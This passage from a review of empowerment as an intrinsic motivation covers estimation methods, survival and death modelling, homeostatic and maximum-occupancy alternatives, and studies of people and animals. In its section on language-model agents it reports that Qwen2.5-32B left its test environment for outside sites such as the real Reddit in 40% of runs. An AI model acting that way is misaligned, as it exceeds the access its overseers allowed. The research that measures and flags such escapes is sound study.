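In worlds small enough to calculate empowerment exactly, the estimates were close to the true values, with a correlation of 1.00 in a world with two rooms. Empowerment was highest at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room and, with two rooms, at a spot near both doors. The method also worked from images in worlds that the agent could change. When a locked door separated two rooms, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. Mohamed and Rezende also put their agents in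 danger from lava and a predator.

### Counting skills instead of action sequences

These worlds were still small, and fixed action sequences work poorly when an agent has to react to events. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, replace the sequences with skills. Each skill is a policy, labeled by a list of numbers, that responds to what happens. An agent has high empowerment in a state if it can carry out many skills from there that lead to recognizably different results.

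The agent learns two policies. The first is a skill policy. A classifier predicts which skill the agent was using from the starting state and a later state, and the easier the skill is to predict, the more reward the policy receives. This increases effective empowerment, and the resulting estimate is a lower bound on the potential empowerment of the starting state. The second policy receives that estimate, averaged over eight random skills, as its reward, so it learns to go to states from which many skills work. In each training run, the agent follows the second policy first and then carries out a random skill from wherever it ends up, so the skills develop in the places the agent reaches.

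In simulated tests of the method, a four-legged robot called an ant walked to the central area of a closed arena and stayed there, then used its skills to move off in different directions. In a task with a ball, where only the ball's position counted towards empowerment, the ant walked to the ball and used its skills to kick it in various directions. In a third task, a robot gripper moved behind three cubes, where it could use its skills to knock them in different directions.

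For comparison, the researchers ran Mohamed and Rezende's method and LatentGCE, which learns a simplified model of the world. With either method, the ant barely moved when its whole body counted toward empowerment, and it did not reach the ball consistently. With LatentGCE, the ant sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where there is less to do with it. The comparison is imperfect because neither method had complete public code, so the researchers had to write their own versions.

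The third task was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. The game has 17 actions, and each situation is represented by 1,345 numbers. After a billion steps of training, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without outside rewards. In one run it collected wood and made a crafting table and a wooden sword. Its skills then included making a pickaxe, collecting stone and building a furnace.

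The modellers also affected this result by counting only the agent's inventory towards empowerment and leaving out its health, hunger and thirst. Otherwise the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to control its own health precisely, including how to make it worse. The modellers therefore had to exclude the quantities that an organism keeps within bounds, even though the drive is meant to resemble an organism's.

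The number of achievements is also a doubtful measure of how well the agent maximizes empowerment. The classifier's score is a lower bound on empowerment only after a correction. Because this correction discourages exploration, the researchers phased it in during training. Without it, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, but its estimates no longer had a clear relation to empowerment. When the correction was applied from the start, the agent unlocked far fewer. Much of the agent's success in the game may therefore come from exploration that empowerment does not reward.

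### Using one distribution to probe and to act

In most of these methods the agent calculates its empowerment with one set of actions and then carries out others. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Earlier controllers for continuous systems measured how widely the results would spread if small random variations were added to doing nothing, then used the slope of this measure to choose which way to push. The new method measures the spread around a planned sequence of actions instead, and searches for the plan that makes it largest. The agent carries out the first action of that plan and then plans again.

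Researchers dropped a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, from above the ground. It fell, got up and stayed in a crouch, which gave it more control than standing straight. The earlier type of controller could not stabilize the hopper.

They also tested pendulums that started hanging down and had to swing up. The task reward counted only the time a pendulum spent within about 6 degrees of upright, so the agent got no guidance until it was nearly there. With this reward alone, all four search methods failed on every pendulum. The table gives the share of time upright after the initial swing, first with empowerment alone and then with the task reward added.

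| Search method | Single pendulum | Cart and pole | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 50%, 95% | 22%, 79% | 0%, 0% |
| Predictive sampling | 49%, 78% | 81%, 100% | 0%, 86% |
| Cross-entropy method | 59%, 100% | 76%, 99% | 3%, 46% |
| Path integral control | 23%, 93% | 24%, 60% | 0%, 0% |

Empowerment clearly helped the agent find the goal, but the test favoured it because the goal, the upright position, also gives the agent a lot of control. The method needs many simulated runs to work reliably and is very sensitive to the horizon. A longer horizon is not always better, and Chung and colleagues have no general way to choose one.

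### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

Researchers can also measure the empowerment of agents that do not maximize it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, did this for language models that play text games, browse websites and use software tools. They measured effective empowerment, which they define as the average of

log₂ [P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)]

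Song and colleagues estimate how much better an observer can predict a later state from the current one if they also know the agent's latest action. Counting states does not work because text can describe the same situation in many ways. Instead, they turn the text into lists of numbers and train networks to pick out the real later observation from among others, once with the action and once without it. The estimate is the difference between the two scores. In simple games, where they could also calculate the values directly, the rank correlation between the estimates and the calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94.

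When the models had to act without first reasoning in words, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Remembering the last three steps raised empowerment in the puzzle from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

Four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and o3, were compared on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Empowerment rose with task reward on three of the four kinds of site, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The two were unrelated on the shopping site, possibly because those tasks depended on reasoning about prices. The correlation was only 0.39 when all the sites were pooled, but simpler measures of how much an agent's behaviour varied correlated even less with reward.

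Some high empowerment scores had little to do with competence. The model Qwen2.5-32B did badly on tasks in a copy of Reddit, but its empowerment was high because in 40% of its runs it left the test environment for outside sites such as the real Reddit. In a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, the smaller models scored higher because they invented invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. These cases count against empowerment as a measure of ability, though a high score like Qwen2.5-32B's might be a useful warning that an agent has left its test environment.

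To test such a use directly, Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could log in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones, even though logging in earned no reward. The difference was significant for passwords but not for usernames, which are useless without the right password. The estimation method is approximate and can give negative values.

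### What the drive does not do

An empowerment maximizer does not seek novelty, and it values information only if the information increases its control. Salge and colleagues contrast empowerment with artificial curiosity, which rewards an agent for learning. An empowerment maximizer that knows little about its surroundings has no reason to explore if its empowerment is already high where it is. The agent in the T-maze of Wilson and colleagues gains from visiting the cue only because the cue lets it predict the results of its actions.

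Some researchers have nevertheless suggested that empowerment could lead to exploration, because an agent needs a good model of the world to control it. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested this in grid worlds that gave a reward only for reaching a goal. They compared an ordinary learning agent with two that got an extra reward, one for novelty and the other for a quantity related to empowerment. In a world of three connected rooms, the ordinary agent took 6.7 million steps on average to master the task, the empowerment agent 670,000 and the novelty agent 330,000. In a world with a key and a locked door, there was no significant difference between the agents. In a third, with a key in a side room, the empowerment agent was the fastest, at 210,000 steps, compared with 250,000 for the ordinary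 agent and 280,000 for the novelty agent. But the empowerment reward measured how much the agent's latest action helped to predict what it sensed next, which is closer to effective than to potential empowerment. The results are therefore weak evidence about an agent that seeks out states with many options and stays there.

Such an agent can also get stuck on something trivial. Belikov's example is a switch with many settings, which is easy to control and responds at once. He compares getting stuck there to addiction to computer games. He doubts that any change to the agent itself would solve the problem, and suggests giving the agent a limited supply of energy so that it cannot stay at the switch forever.

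The drive also does not lead an agent to a goal that offers few options. Salge and colleagues give this as a clear reason not to use empowerment for tasks where the desired state is not highly empowered. Song and colleagues similarly point out that one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. A robot's charging dock may be a goal with few options. If the robot can leave the dock only by reversing and has a short horizon, it has fewer options there than in the middle of the room, where it may stay until its battery is nearly flat.

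## Whether maximizing empowerment keeps an agent alive

A robot that stays in the middle of the room until its battery is nearly flat looks after itself poorly. Yet there is a simple argument that empowerment maximizers should avoid death. A dead agent cannot affect anything it senses, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that seeks high empowerment will therefore try to stay alive, even if no one has told it that death is bad. In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues hoped that homeostasis and avoiding danger would turn out to be special cases of the drive for empowerment.

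### Death as zero empowerment

The formula for empowerment has no term for death, so a modeller has to add an assumption about it. Klyubin and colleagues assume, in a footnote to their example of the predator in the maze, that all of an agent's actions have the same effect once it is dead.

In many computer games, a player who dies reappears at the start of the level. If the maze worked this way instead, and the start lay in an open area, being eaten could raise the agent's empowerment and give it a reason to approach the predator. The drive is the same in both versions of the maze, so the agent's caution in the first comes from the rule that death ends all its influence. Whether death does the same to an organism is a separate question.

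Even with the assumption in place, an empowerment maximizer may take deadly risks, because a score of zero is low but not infinitely bad. The robot at the plank accepted a one in ten chance of falling into the pit to raise its empowerment from 2 bits to 3, and it would accept the same chance if the fall killed it.

Death also counts as an outcome the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent on a line can step left, step right or stay. In two steps it can reach five positions, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If a fatal drop is two cells to the right, "dead" replaces one of the five positions and empowerment is still 2.32 bits. If the drop is in the next cell, four outcomes remain and empowerment is 2 bits. Danger therefore lowers empowerment only when it reduces the total number of outcomes the agent can reach.

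### Three agents and one food supply

Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, tested the drive where food was scarce. Three simulated agents took turns to eat from one stock, which held at most 12 units and grew by 0, 1 or 2 units at each turn, depending on the run. An agent was satisfied, in need or dead, and could eat or idle. Eating took 2 units and left the agent satisfied. A satisfied agent that didn't eat fell back to being in need, and an agent in need that didn't eat died, so each agent had to eat at least every second round. All three started in need, and each run lasted eight rounds. As in the 2005 footnote, a dead agent's actions had no effect.

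The agents could sense only their own condition and the size of the stock, so they had to guess how much the others would eat. Some at first expected greedy companions, who eat at every turn, and others expected parsimonious ones, who eat half the time. They slowly adjusted these expectations when their predictions failed. At each turn, an agent chose the action with the higher expected empowerment, which the researchers calculated for horizons of one to ten actions.

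Guckelsberger and Polani defined scarcity as the share of greedy demand that the supply could not meet. Three agents that eat at every turn for eight rounds need 48 units. A full stock that grows by one unit per turn supplies 36 of these, which gives a scarcity of 0.25. A full stock that never grows supplies 12, which gives 0.75. The agents' strategies depended on both scarcity and expectations:

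| Scarcity | Agents expecting greedy companions | Agents expecting parsimonious companions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Risk-seeking: with a horizon above one, they eat constantly and prefer a low stock | Nearly the same, but undecided when the stock is high |
| 0.25 | Risk-averse: they prefer a high stock | Mixed: they eat when the stock is high and save when it is low |
| 0.75 | Often helpless: in many states no action makes a difference | Parsimonious from the start, with a horizon above three |

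An agent that maximizes empowerment prefers a low food stock because it can reach more stock levels from there. When food grows as fast as three greedy agents can eat it, an agent can raise the stock by idling but can never lower it. Keeping the stock low is risky because the food may run out if the others eat more than the agent expects.

The researchers ran 21,600 simulations, with horizons of one to eight actions, to see which agents survived. What agents expected of their companions made little difference to survival over the full eight rounds. But when scarcity was above 0.47, agents that expected parsimonious companions were much more likely to be alive after four rounds. At a scarcity of 0.75, all three were still alive even with a horizon of one action. The stock of 12 units is exactly enough for three agents to eat every second round for four rounds. At 0.47, agents did equally badly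 with either expectation, because the first round supplied only 5 units and three hungry agents need 6.

Guckelsberger and Polani found little difference over eight rounds, then turned to the four-round figures, arguing that living as long as possible is a more realistic goal than lasting the whole experiment. This is reasonable, but the result would be more convincing if they had chosen the measure in advance. The experiment also compared agents with different expectations, not different drives. It included no agents that acted at random or simply ate when hungry, so it cannot show that empowerment kept agents alive better than a simpler rule would have. The agents also had only two actions, one of which was eating, so there was little to distract them from food.

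A long horizon could remove an agent's reason to stay alive. At a scarcity of 0.75, agents that expected greedy companions had at most 1 bit of empowerment in any state with a horizon of four, and none with a horizon of six. An agent that foresees its death whatever it does scores dying now and dying in five rounds the same, at zero, so it has no reason to eat even when it could. Guckelsberger and Polani call such agents "helpless over the long term" and report that they sometimes behaved suicidally. Agents with a horizon of one action also did so when the stock was below 7 units. The researchers recommend matching the horizon to the time an agent can survive, which would require the agent to know that time.

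### Noticing hunger too late

A short horizon causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agent on the line carries a store of energy. Every step uses one unit, even if the agent stays where it is, and at zero it freezes. Food is out of reach. With two or more units left, whether two or a hundred, the agent can reach five positions in two steps, so its two-step empowerment is 2.32 bits. With one unit it can reach three positions, which gives 1.58 bits, and with none it has 0 bits.

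Suppose food somewhere on the line refills the store whenever the agent reaches it, and the sensor reports only the agent's position. While the agent has three or more units, all its actions lead to states worth 2.32 bits, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. It first has a reason to walk towards food when it is down to two units, and by then it can only reach food that is at most two steps away. In general, with a horizon of n steps, food starts to affect the agent's choices when it has n units left. If the sensor also reports energy, eating adds new outcomes and food attracts the agent earlier, but only when the food is close.

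*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* describes a similar agent with a horizon of five steps on a 5-by-5 grid. Two opposite corners, eight steps apart, had food sources, but food was not always available. Every step used one unit of energy, and at zero the agent could no longer move. The agent went to one source and explored only the area around it. The researchers didn't try a horizon of ten steps, which would have covered both sources, because the calculation would have taken too long.

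Klyubin and colleagues had an answer to this kind of objection. In 2008 they called the horizon the main free variable of their model and gave the example of a predator chasing its prey. The chase uses time and energy, so it lowers the predator's empowerment in the short term. But if the predator catches and eats the prey, it will live longer and be able to do more, so its long-term empowerment rises. They concluded that, with a long enough horizon, self-sustaining systems that maximize empowerment would pursue specific targets such as food.

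This works for the agent on the line, which will set off in time if its horizon is at least as long as its distance from the food. But an animal that can go a week between meals might need a week-long horizon, and it would have to predict what its actions could lead to that far ahead. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a local measure that gives quick feedback without such long-range knowledge. The starving agents of 2014 also show that a longer horizon can be worse than a shorter one once death lies within it.

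### States from which an agent can live for ever

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that the Frenchman Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, offers a more direct way to say which states are safe. Let K be the set of states within the limits of survival, such as all those in which the agent has some energy left. The viability kernel of K is the set of states from which some path stays in K for ever:

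Viab(K) = {s in K : some sequence of actions from s keeps every later state in K}

In a world with finitely many states and no randomness, one can find the kernel by starting with K, deleting every state from which all actions lead outside the remaining set, and repeating until no more can be deleted. On the line with a food source that always refills the store, the kernel consists of the states in which the agent has at least as many units of energy as there are steps to the food. If there is no food anywhere, the kernel is empty and the agent eventually dies whatever state it starts in, although its two-step empowerment stays at 2.32 bits until it is down to its last unit of energy.

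A state in the kernel can also have low empowerment. For example, an agent might be on a narrow ledge that runs all the way round a mountain, where at each step one action takes it safely forward and every other action makes it fall to its death. The agent can walk round for ever, so it is in the kernel. But however long the horizon, it can bring about only two outcomes, being further along the ledge or being dead, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

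Suppose the agent reaches a fork where it can step onto this ledge or into a sealed corridor that will flood three steps after it enters. It can move freely in both directions in the corridor, so its two-step empowerment on entering is 2.32 bits. An agent that maximizes two-step empowerment chooses the corridor and drowns. With a three-step horizon, its empowerment in the corridor is 0 bits because every path ends in the same state, death, so the agent chooses the ledge. A longer horizon solves this case, but the same trap works against any fixed horizon if the flood comes one step after the horizon ends.

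Empowerment and the kernel largely agree for the pole on the cart. Klyubin and colleagues mapped which push their agent would choose for each angle and speed of the pole, and marked two regions where neither push can prevent the pole from eventually falling. If survival means keeping the pole up, these are the states outside the kernel. The agent avoided them with a horizon of ten pushes, or 0.6 seconds, because a badly tilted pole falls within that time. An organism can usually take many more than ten actions before it starves.

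The upright pole also illustrates a tendency that may be dangerous elsewhere. According to *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space*, empowerment maximizers prefer states where actions have large and predictable effects, such as unstable fixed points. An unstable fixed point is a position, like the upright pole's, where a system can rest but a small push sends it far away. Such positions offer a lot of control, but a single mistake there can be fatal for an agent such as a climber on a ridge.

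However, the kernel does not distinguish comfortable states from barely safe ones. An agent that has four units of energy and is four steps from food is in the kernel, but one wasted step would kill it. A graded measure such as empowerment could in principle reward a margin of safety, as Di Paolo's adaptivity requires, if it starts to fall early enough.

### Rewarding the reduction of need

One way to get an earlier warning is to reward the agent for meeting its bodily needs. In the 2010s Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to keep its internal state close to a set point. They built on the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of 1943 that animals act to reduce their drives. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) explains that the drive, D, measures how far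 the internal state is from its set point. The reward for a step is proportional to the reduction in drive, so in the simplest case

reward = D(before) − D(after)

The value of food depends on how hungry the agent is. Suppose the set point is 10 units of energy and the drive is the distance from it. An agent with 4 units that eats a meal of 3 units ends up with 7, so its drive falls from 6 to 3 and it receives a reward of 3. An agent with 9 units that eats the same meal ends up with 12, so its drive rises from 1 to 2 and it receives a reward of −1.

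Keramati and Gutkin showed that an agent that maximizes its discounted rewards also minimizes its discounted drives. Writing out the sum makes this clear:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its present drive, D₀, so it can only increase the total by keeping its later drives low.

This formula has no term for death, so the designer again has to decide how to represent it. If the agent starves at zero energy and the rewards stop, the total is the same as if the drive had stayed at 10 forever, which makes starvation the worst possible end. If the designer instead gave a penalty equal to the drive at every step and stopped counting at death, a hungry agent with no food in reach would do best to die as soon as possible, because dying would end the penalties.

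*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, argues that this combination allows biological agents to learn complex survival strategies. However, somebody has to choose the variables and their set points, which Klyubin and colleagues wanted to avoid. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that the variables are not arbitrary, because the agent's viability depends on them.

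The same paper describes a feature of real bodies, vulnerability, that could also help an empowerment maximizer. A body is vulnerable if its internal state affects its ability to regulate that state, so that regulation gets harder as the body deteriorates. The agent on the line is not vulnerable until it freezes. If it became so weak below 10 units that it could move only every second step, its two-step empowerment would drop from 2.32 to 1.58 bits at that point, long before it starved. How well empowerment signals approaching death therefore depends partly on whether the body weakens gradually.

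### Acting for as long as possible

The maximum occupancy principle does without set points. It proposes that agents try to move through as many different sequences of actions and states as they can, and treats food and other rewards as means of keeping this up. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives the quantity that such an agent maximizes as the average of

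Σ γᵗ [αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is at step t, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. The experiments mostly set β to zero, so only variety of action counts. Empowerment, by contrast, also counts options the agent never uses.

For an agent with an energy store and no food anywhere on the line, the best policy is to choose at random among the three actions, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for every step the agent has left to live. The table compares this total with two-step empowerment and with the drive, using a set point of 10 and γ = 0.99.

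| Energy left | Two-step empowerment | Homeostatic drive | Maximum occupancy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 bits | 0 | 15.2 bits |
| 5 | 2.32 bits | 5 | 7.8 bits |
| 2 | 2.32 bits | 8 | 3.2 bits |
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 9 | 1.6 bits |
| 0 | 0 bits | 10 | 0 bits |

The occupancy value falls with each unit of energy the agent loses, because each unit allows another choice. Occupancy also takes less computation than empowerment over long horizons. With γ at 0.99, the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead, and computation grows only in proportion to planning depth.

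Death is modelled as an absorbing state, meaning it leads only to itself. Shutdown has a similar role in the theorems on power-seeking. A dead agent has only one "action", so it gains no more entropy. In the grid with two food sources, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* reports that the maximum occupancy agent wandered widely when it had more than about 15 of its 30 units of energy, and headed for food when it had less. It travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, although it had no explicit goal to eat or explore.

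Kiefer objects that this caution depends on an unrealistic picture of death. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and its matter disperses, which increases entropy. Death should then attract an agent that maximizes entropy, unless the model separates the agent from its environment in advance. The objection is strongest when β is positive. If a dead agent's state kept changing at random like a coin toss, a maximum occupancy agent with β = 1 would gain 1 bit per step for as long as the changes continued. When β is zero, random changes of state add nothing to the quantity the agent maximizes. Kiefer replies that dividing the world into actions and states already assumes an agent that has to stay in one piece.

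This objection is weaker against empowerment. The coin tosses would not depend on the agent's actions, so the mutual information between actions and readings would be zero. An empowerment maximizer therefore has no reason to seek a disorderly death, although its model must still include the fact that it can't act once dead.

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, makes the aversion to death explicit. An agent chooses actions that minimize its expected free energy, which consists of risk (how far the outcomes it expects differ from those it prefers) and ambiguity (how little its observations will reveal about the state of the world). Kiefer cites an argument by Friston and colleagues that empowerment is the special case in which all plans are equally risky. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) note that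 the preferred outcomes come from outside the agent, so a designer who wants it to live has to make death an outcome it does not prefer. The strength of that preference greatly affects the agent's behavior. In the grid with two food sources, giving zero energy a preference of one in a million implied a penalty of 1,382 for dying, and the agent lived long but used little of the grid. With a penalty of 0, agents whose choices were partly random came to prefer near-starvation to a full store. The researchers who ran this test settled on a penalty of 100. With this penalty, the most predictable agent they tested spent 99.8% of its time at one food source and survived for 4,883 steps on average, compared with 539 for the most random one. Another active inference agent lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent but travelled between the sources only 3.8 times per thousand steps.

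### The energy cost of control

Standard empowerment counts an option at full value even if using it would exhaust the agent. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule, which is the information an agent can send through its actions to its sensors divided by the average energy this takes. For a whole robot, the paper recommends counting the energy used for sensing, communication and computation as well as movement. If an agent calculates its own empowerment, the energy used for that calculation would therefore count too.

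The ratio can be misleading if it leaves out the energy an agent uses while idle. Suppose a robot can either stay put for free or hop for 1 joule, and can sense which it did. If it hops half the time, it sends 1 bit for an average of half a joule, or 2 bits per joule. If it hops one time in ten, it sends 0.47 bits for a tenth of a joule, or 4.7 bits per joule. The ratio keeps rising without limit as the robot hops less often. If the robot also uses 1 joule per step to stay switched on, the best possible ratio is 0.69 bits per joule, which it reaches by hopping 38% of the time. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend reporting the idle energy and the extra energy for control separately. The distinction matters even more for organisms, which must use energy to stay alive whether or not they act.

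A good ratio does not keep an agent alive, since an efficient agent can still run out of energy. Takahashi and Hayashi's preferred measure is more useful here. It is a curve showing the greatest empowerment an agent can have if its actions use no more than a given amount of energy, E₀, on average. They intend it for comparing the efficiency of machines, but a designer could also use it in a drive by setting E₀ to the energy an agent can spare and still get back to food. The agent's empowerment would then start to fall while it could still get there. But because E₀ limits only average energy use, a rare action that would exhaust the agent could still count toward its empowerment, so a cautious designer would need to strictly limit the energy used by every sequence of actions. The designer would also have to tell the agent what it eats and how much it needs, or give it some way of finding out.

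## Whether people, animals and evolution favour empowerment

A drive can spread through a species even if it sometimes leads an animal to its death. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, explain this by distinguishing the ultimate cause of a behaviour, which is that it helped ancestors survive and reproduce, from its proximate cause, which is the mechanism at work in the animal, such as curiosity. Natural selection favours a mechanism for its average effect. Real animals could therefore have a drive to maximize empowerment even though simulated agents with that drive can starve.

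### The two hypotheses

In their 2013 introduction, Salge and colleagues propose two hypotheses. The behavioural empowerment hypothesis is that evolution has shaped organisms that, when they have no particular goal, "behave as if they were maximising their empowerment". The evolutionary empowerment hypothesis is that adaptation by evolution "increases the empowerment of the resulting organism". Either could be true without the other, because the first is about what an animal does during its life and the second is about the body it is born with.

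The argument for a general drive is that natural selection gives little feedback, so evolution could hardly have prepared an animal for every situation separately. A drive defined only in terms of sensing and acting would also keep working when the bodies of later generations changed.

The behavioural hypothesis has a weak form, that organisms act as if they maximized empowerment, and a strong form, that they compute it. Salge and colleagues endorse only the weak form for living things. Klyubin and colleagues thought in 2008 that organisms were unlikely to measure and optimize empowerment directly.

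The weak form would be doubtful if animals with no pressing need regularly preferred situations in which their actions had less effect on what they sensed. The strong form would be false if nothing in the nervous system tracked empowerment, even if behaviour fitted the model perfectly. The evolutionary hypothesis would be false if species typically lost empowerment as they adapted.

The weak form is hard to refute because a defender can nearly always name a specific goal. A sleeping cat, for example, has very little control over anything, but a defender can point out that it needs sleep. Klyubin and colleagues also suggest that empowerment may have guided evolution early on and later condensed into ordinary drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. If so, even an animal that acted only on hunger and pain would fit the theory. Salge and colleagues admit that the hypotheses may be too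 general to test as they stand, and suggest applying them to particular scenarios.

A good test also has to rule out other motives. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) gives the example of slippery ice, where an agent has low empowerment because it can't control where it will end up. An agent that seeks novelty may be drawn to this randomness, just as it may get stuck watching television static. Empowerment is harder to tell apart from learning progress, which is how quickly uncertainty falls. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes a more refined view of curiosity, in which learning progress is what motivates people. Like an empowerment maximizer, a person motivated this way would ignore static. But they would lose interest in a device after mastering it, whereas an empowerment maximizer would still want to keep it.

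### Players of video games

The largest study of people uses Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players combine elements to make new ones and get no reward for it. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and can make up to 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analyses 4.7 million combinations that 29,493 players tried. It counts an element as empowering if it leads to many others. Life and clay make a human, which leads to 83 further elements, whereas life and space make an alien, which leads to only one.

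The researchers compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead, to estimate how strongly different factors predicted the choice. The regression coefficient was 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty (a preference for elements the player had seldom used). Players were also more likely to continue after making empowering elements, with a coefficient of 0.41.

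However, a combination that fails cannot produce an empowering element, so a player who only wanted to succeed would also appear to seek empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. It was 0.06 once they also accounted for players' habit of reusing recent elements. Another method of separating the two motives gave coefficients of 0.12 to 0.13. The models differ, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the original 0.38, but they suggest that much of the effect came from players choosing combinations that were likely to work. With millions of choices, even a very small effect is statistically significant.

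The researchers then paid people to play simpler versions of the game. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 for 97 players who saw ordinary names and pictures, and −0.05 for 98 players who saw meaningless names and scrambled pictures. This makes sense if people rely on their own model of the world, since nobody can guess that "Vode" will be more useful than "Nide".

The experiment does not separate empowerment from reward, because players earned 10 cents for each new element and could earn more by making empowering ones. The unpaid game has a similar problem, because someone who wants to collect as many elements as possible has good reason to make the ones that lead to many others. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that players may also have been setting themselves goals or trying to learn how the game works.

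*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the survival game Crafter and a measure of empowerment closer to the original definition. In the study, 26 children and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes without being given a goal. Players who achieved more had higher empowerment and visited a greater variety of states. Achievement did not correlate with information gain, which measured how new the players' actions were to them.

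This result is better evidence that good players gain empowerment than that they seek it. The researchers estimated empowerment from each player's own experience, treated untried actions as having random results, and added up the values over all states. A player who tried more things could therefore get a higher score even if curiosity was the only motive. The sample was also small, and Lidayan and colleagues warn that the measures depend on how one describes the game's states.

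### Infants and star machines

Some of the best evidence that people like control for its own sake comes from babies. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments from the 1970s in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a baby's foot to a mobile with a ribbon. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to make the mobile move. In similar experiments, babies kept turning their heads to set off a mobile or lights, even though they barely glanced at the result. They smiled and cooed when they caused the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did.

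The babies saw the same thing in both cases, so pleasure in moving objects can't easily explain their reactions. The reactions fit empowerment, but they also fit a wish to learn what causes what. A later study found that babies alternated between kicking and lying still, which is a good way to test whether kicking matters. Alternating also increases effective empowerment, the information that behaviour actually conveys. A baby that sought only potential empowerment would have no reason to kick once the ribbon was attached.

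Yiu and colleagues tested 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults directly, using three machines that each had three slots and turned one star into another. In the first machine, larger slots produced larger stars. The second produced the same size from every slot, and the third produced random sizes. By choosing a slot, a person can send log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of information through the first machine and none through the other two.

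Most adults understood the difference. When Yiu and colleagues added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star, 81% of adults and 46% of children chose the right slot on the matching machine. The researchers expected 33% from guessing. When asked which machine they would keep to make new things, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the matching machine.

But the behavioural hypothesis concerns what people do when they have no specific goal, so the most relevant question was which machine they would keep to play with. The matching machine was the choice of 59% of adults but only 31% of children, whose choices were spread almost evenly over the three machines and so don't support the hypothesis. The adults' choices are evidence against a simple love of novelty, which would favour the random machine. However, the adults had just used the matching machine to make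 things to order, so they may have liked it because it was useful. The experiment also doesn't rule out learning progress as an explanation, since only the matching machine had a pattern between slots and sizes to learn.

### Frustration and learned helplessness

If people want empowerment, losing it should bother them. In *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control* (Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, 2013), twelve people steered a car along a moving road on a phone. With reliable steering, a player had 1.58 bits of empowerment. Random disturbances to the car reduced this to 0.49 bits, and adding a delay of about 0.3 seconds reduced it further, to 0.06 bits.

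Average frustration rose as empowerment fell. The test statistic (χ² = 13.74) corresponds to a Kendall's W of 0.57, on a scale from 0 (participants did not agree at all on which condition was more frustrating) to 1 (they agreed completely). Nine of the twelve liked the reliable steering best. But noise and delay also made the task harder. People spent more time off the road, where the phone beeped at them, so failure rather than a lack of control may have frustrated them. Distinguishing the two would require varying control while keeping success the same.

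In the 1960s, the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier tested how control over electric shocks affected dogs. Pairs of dogs received identical shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. Later, when every dog could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier, most of the dogs that had had control escaped, while many of the others endured the shocks. Seligman called this learned helplessness, and Salge and colleagues cite the idea as a forerunner of empowerment.

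Because both dogs received the same shocks, the experiment shows that control itself affects later behaviour. It doesn't show that dogs value control for its own sake, because control let them stop the pain. The helpless dogs also failed to use the control they had regained. An empowerment maximizer would do the same if it wrongly believed that its actions made no difference. In 2016 Maier and Seligman revised their explanation and proposed that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged harm, which animals overcome by learning that they have control.

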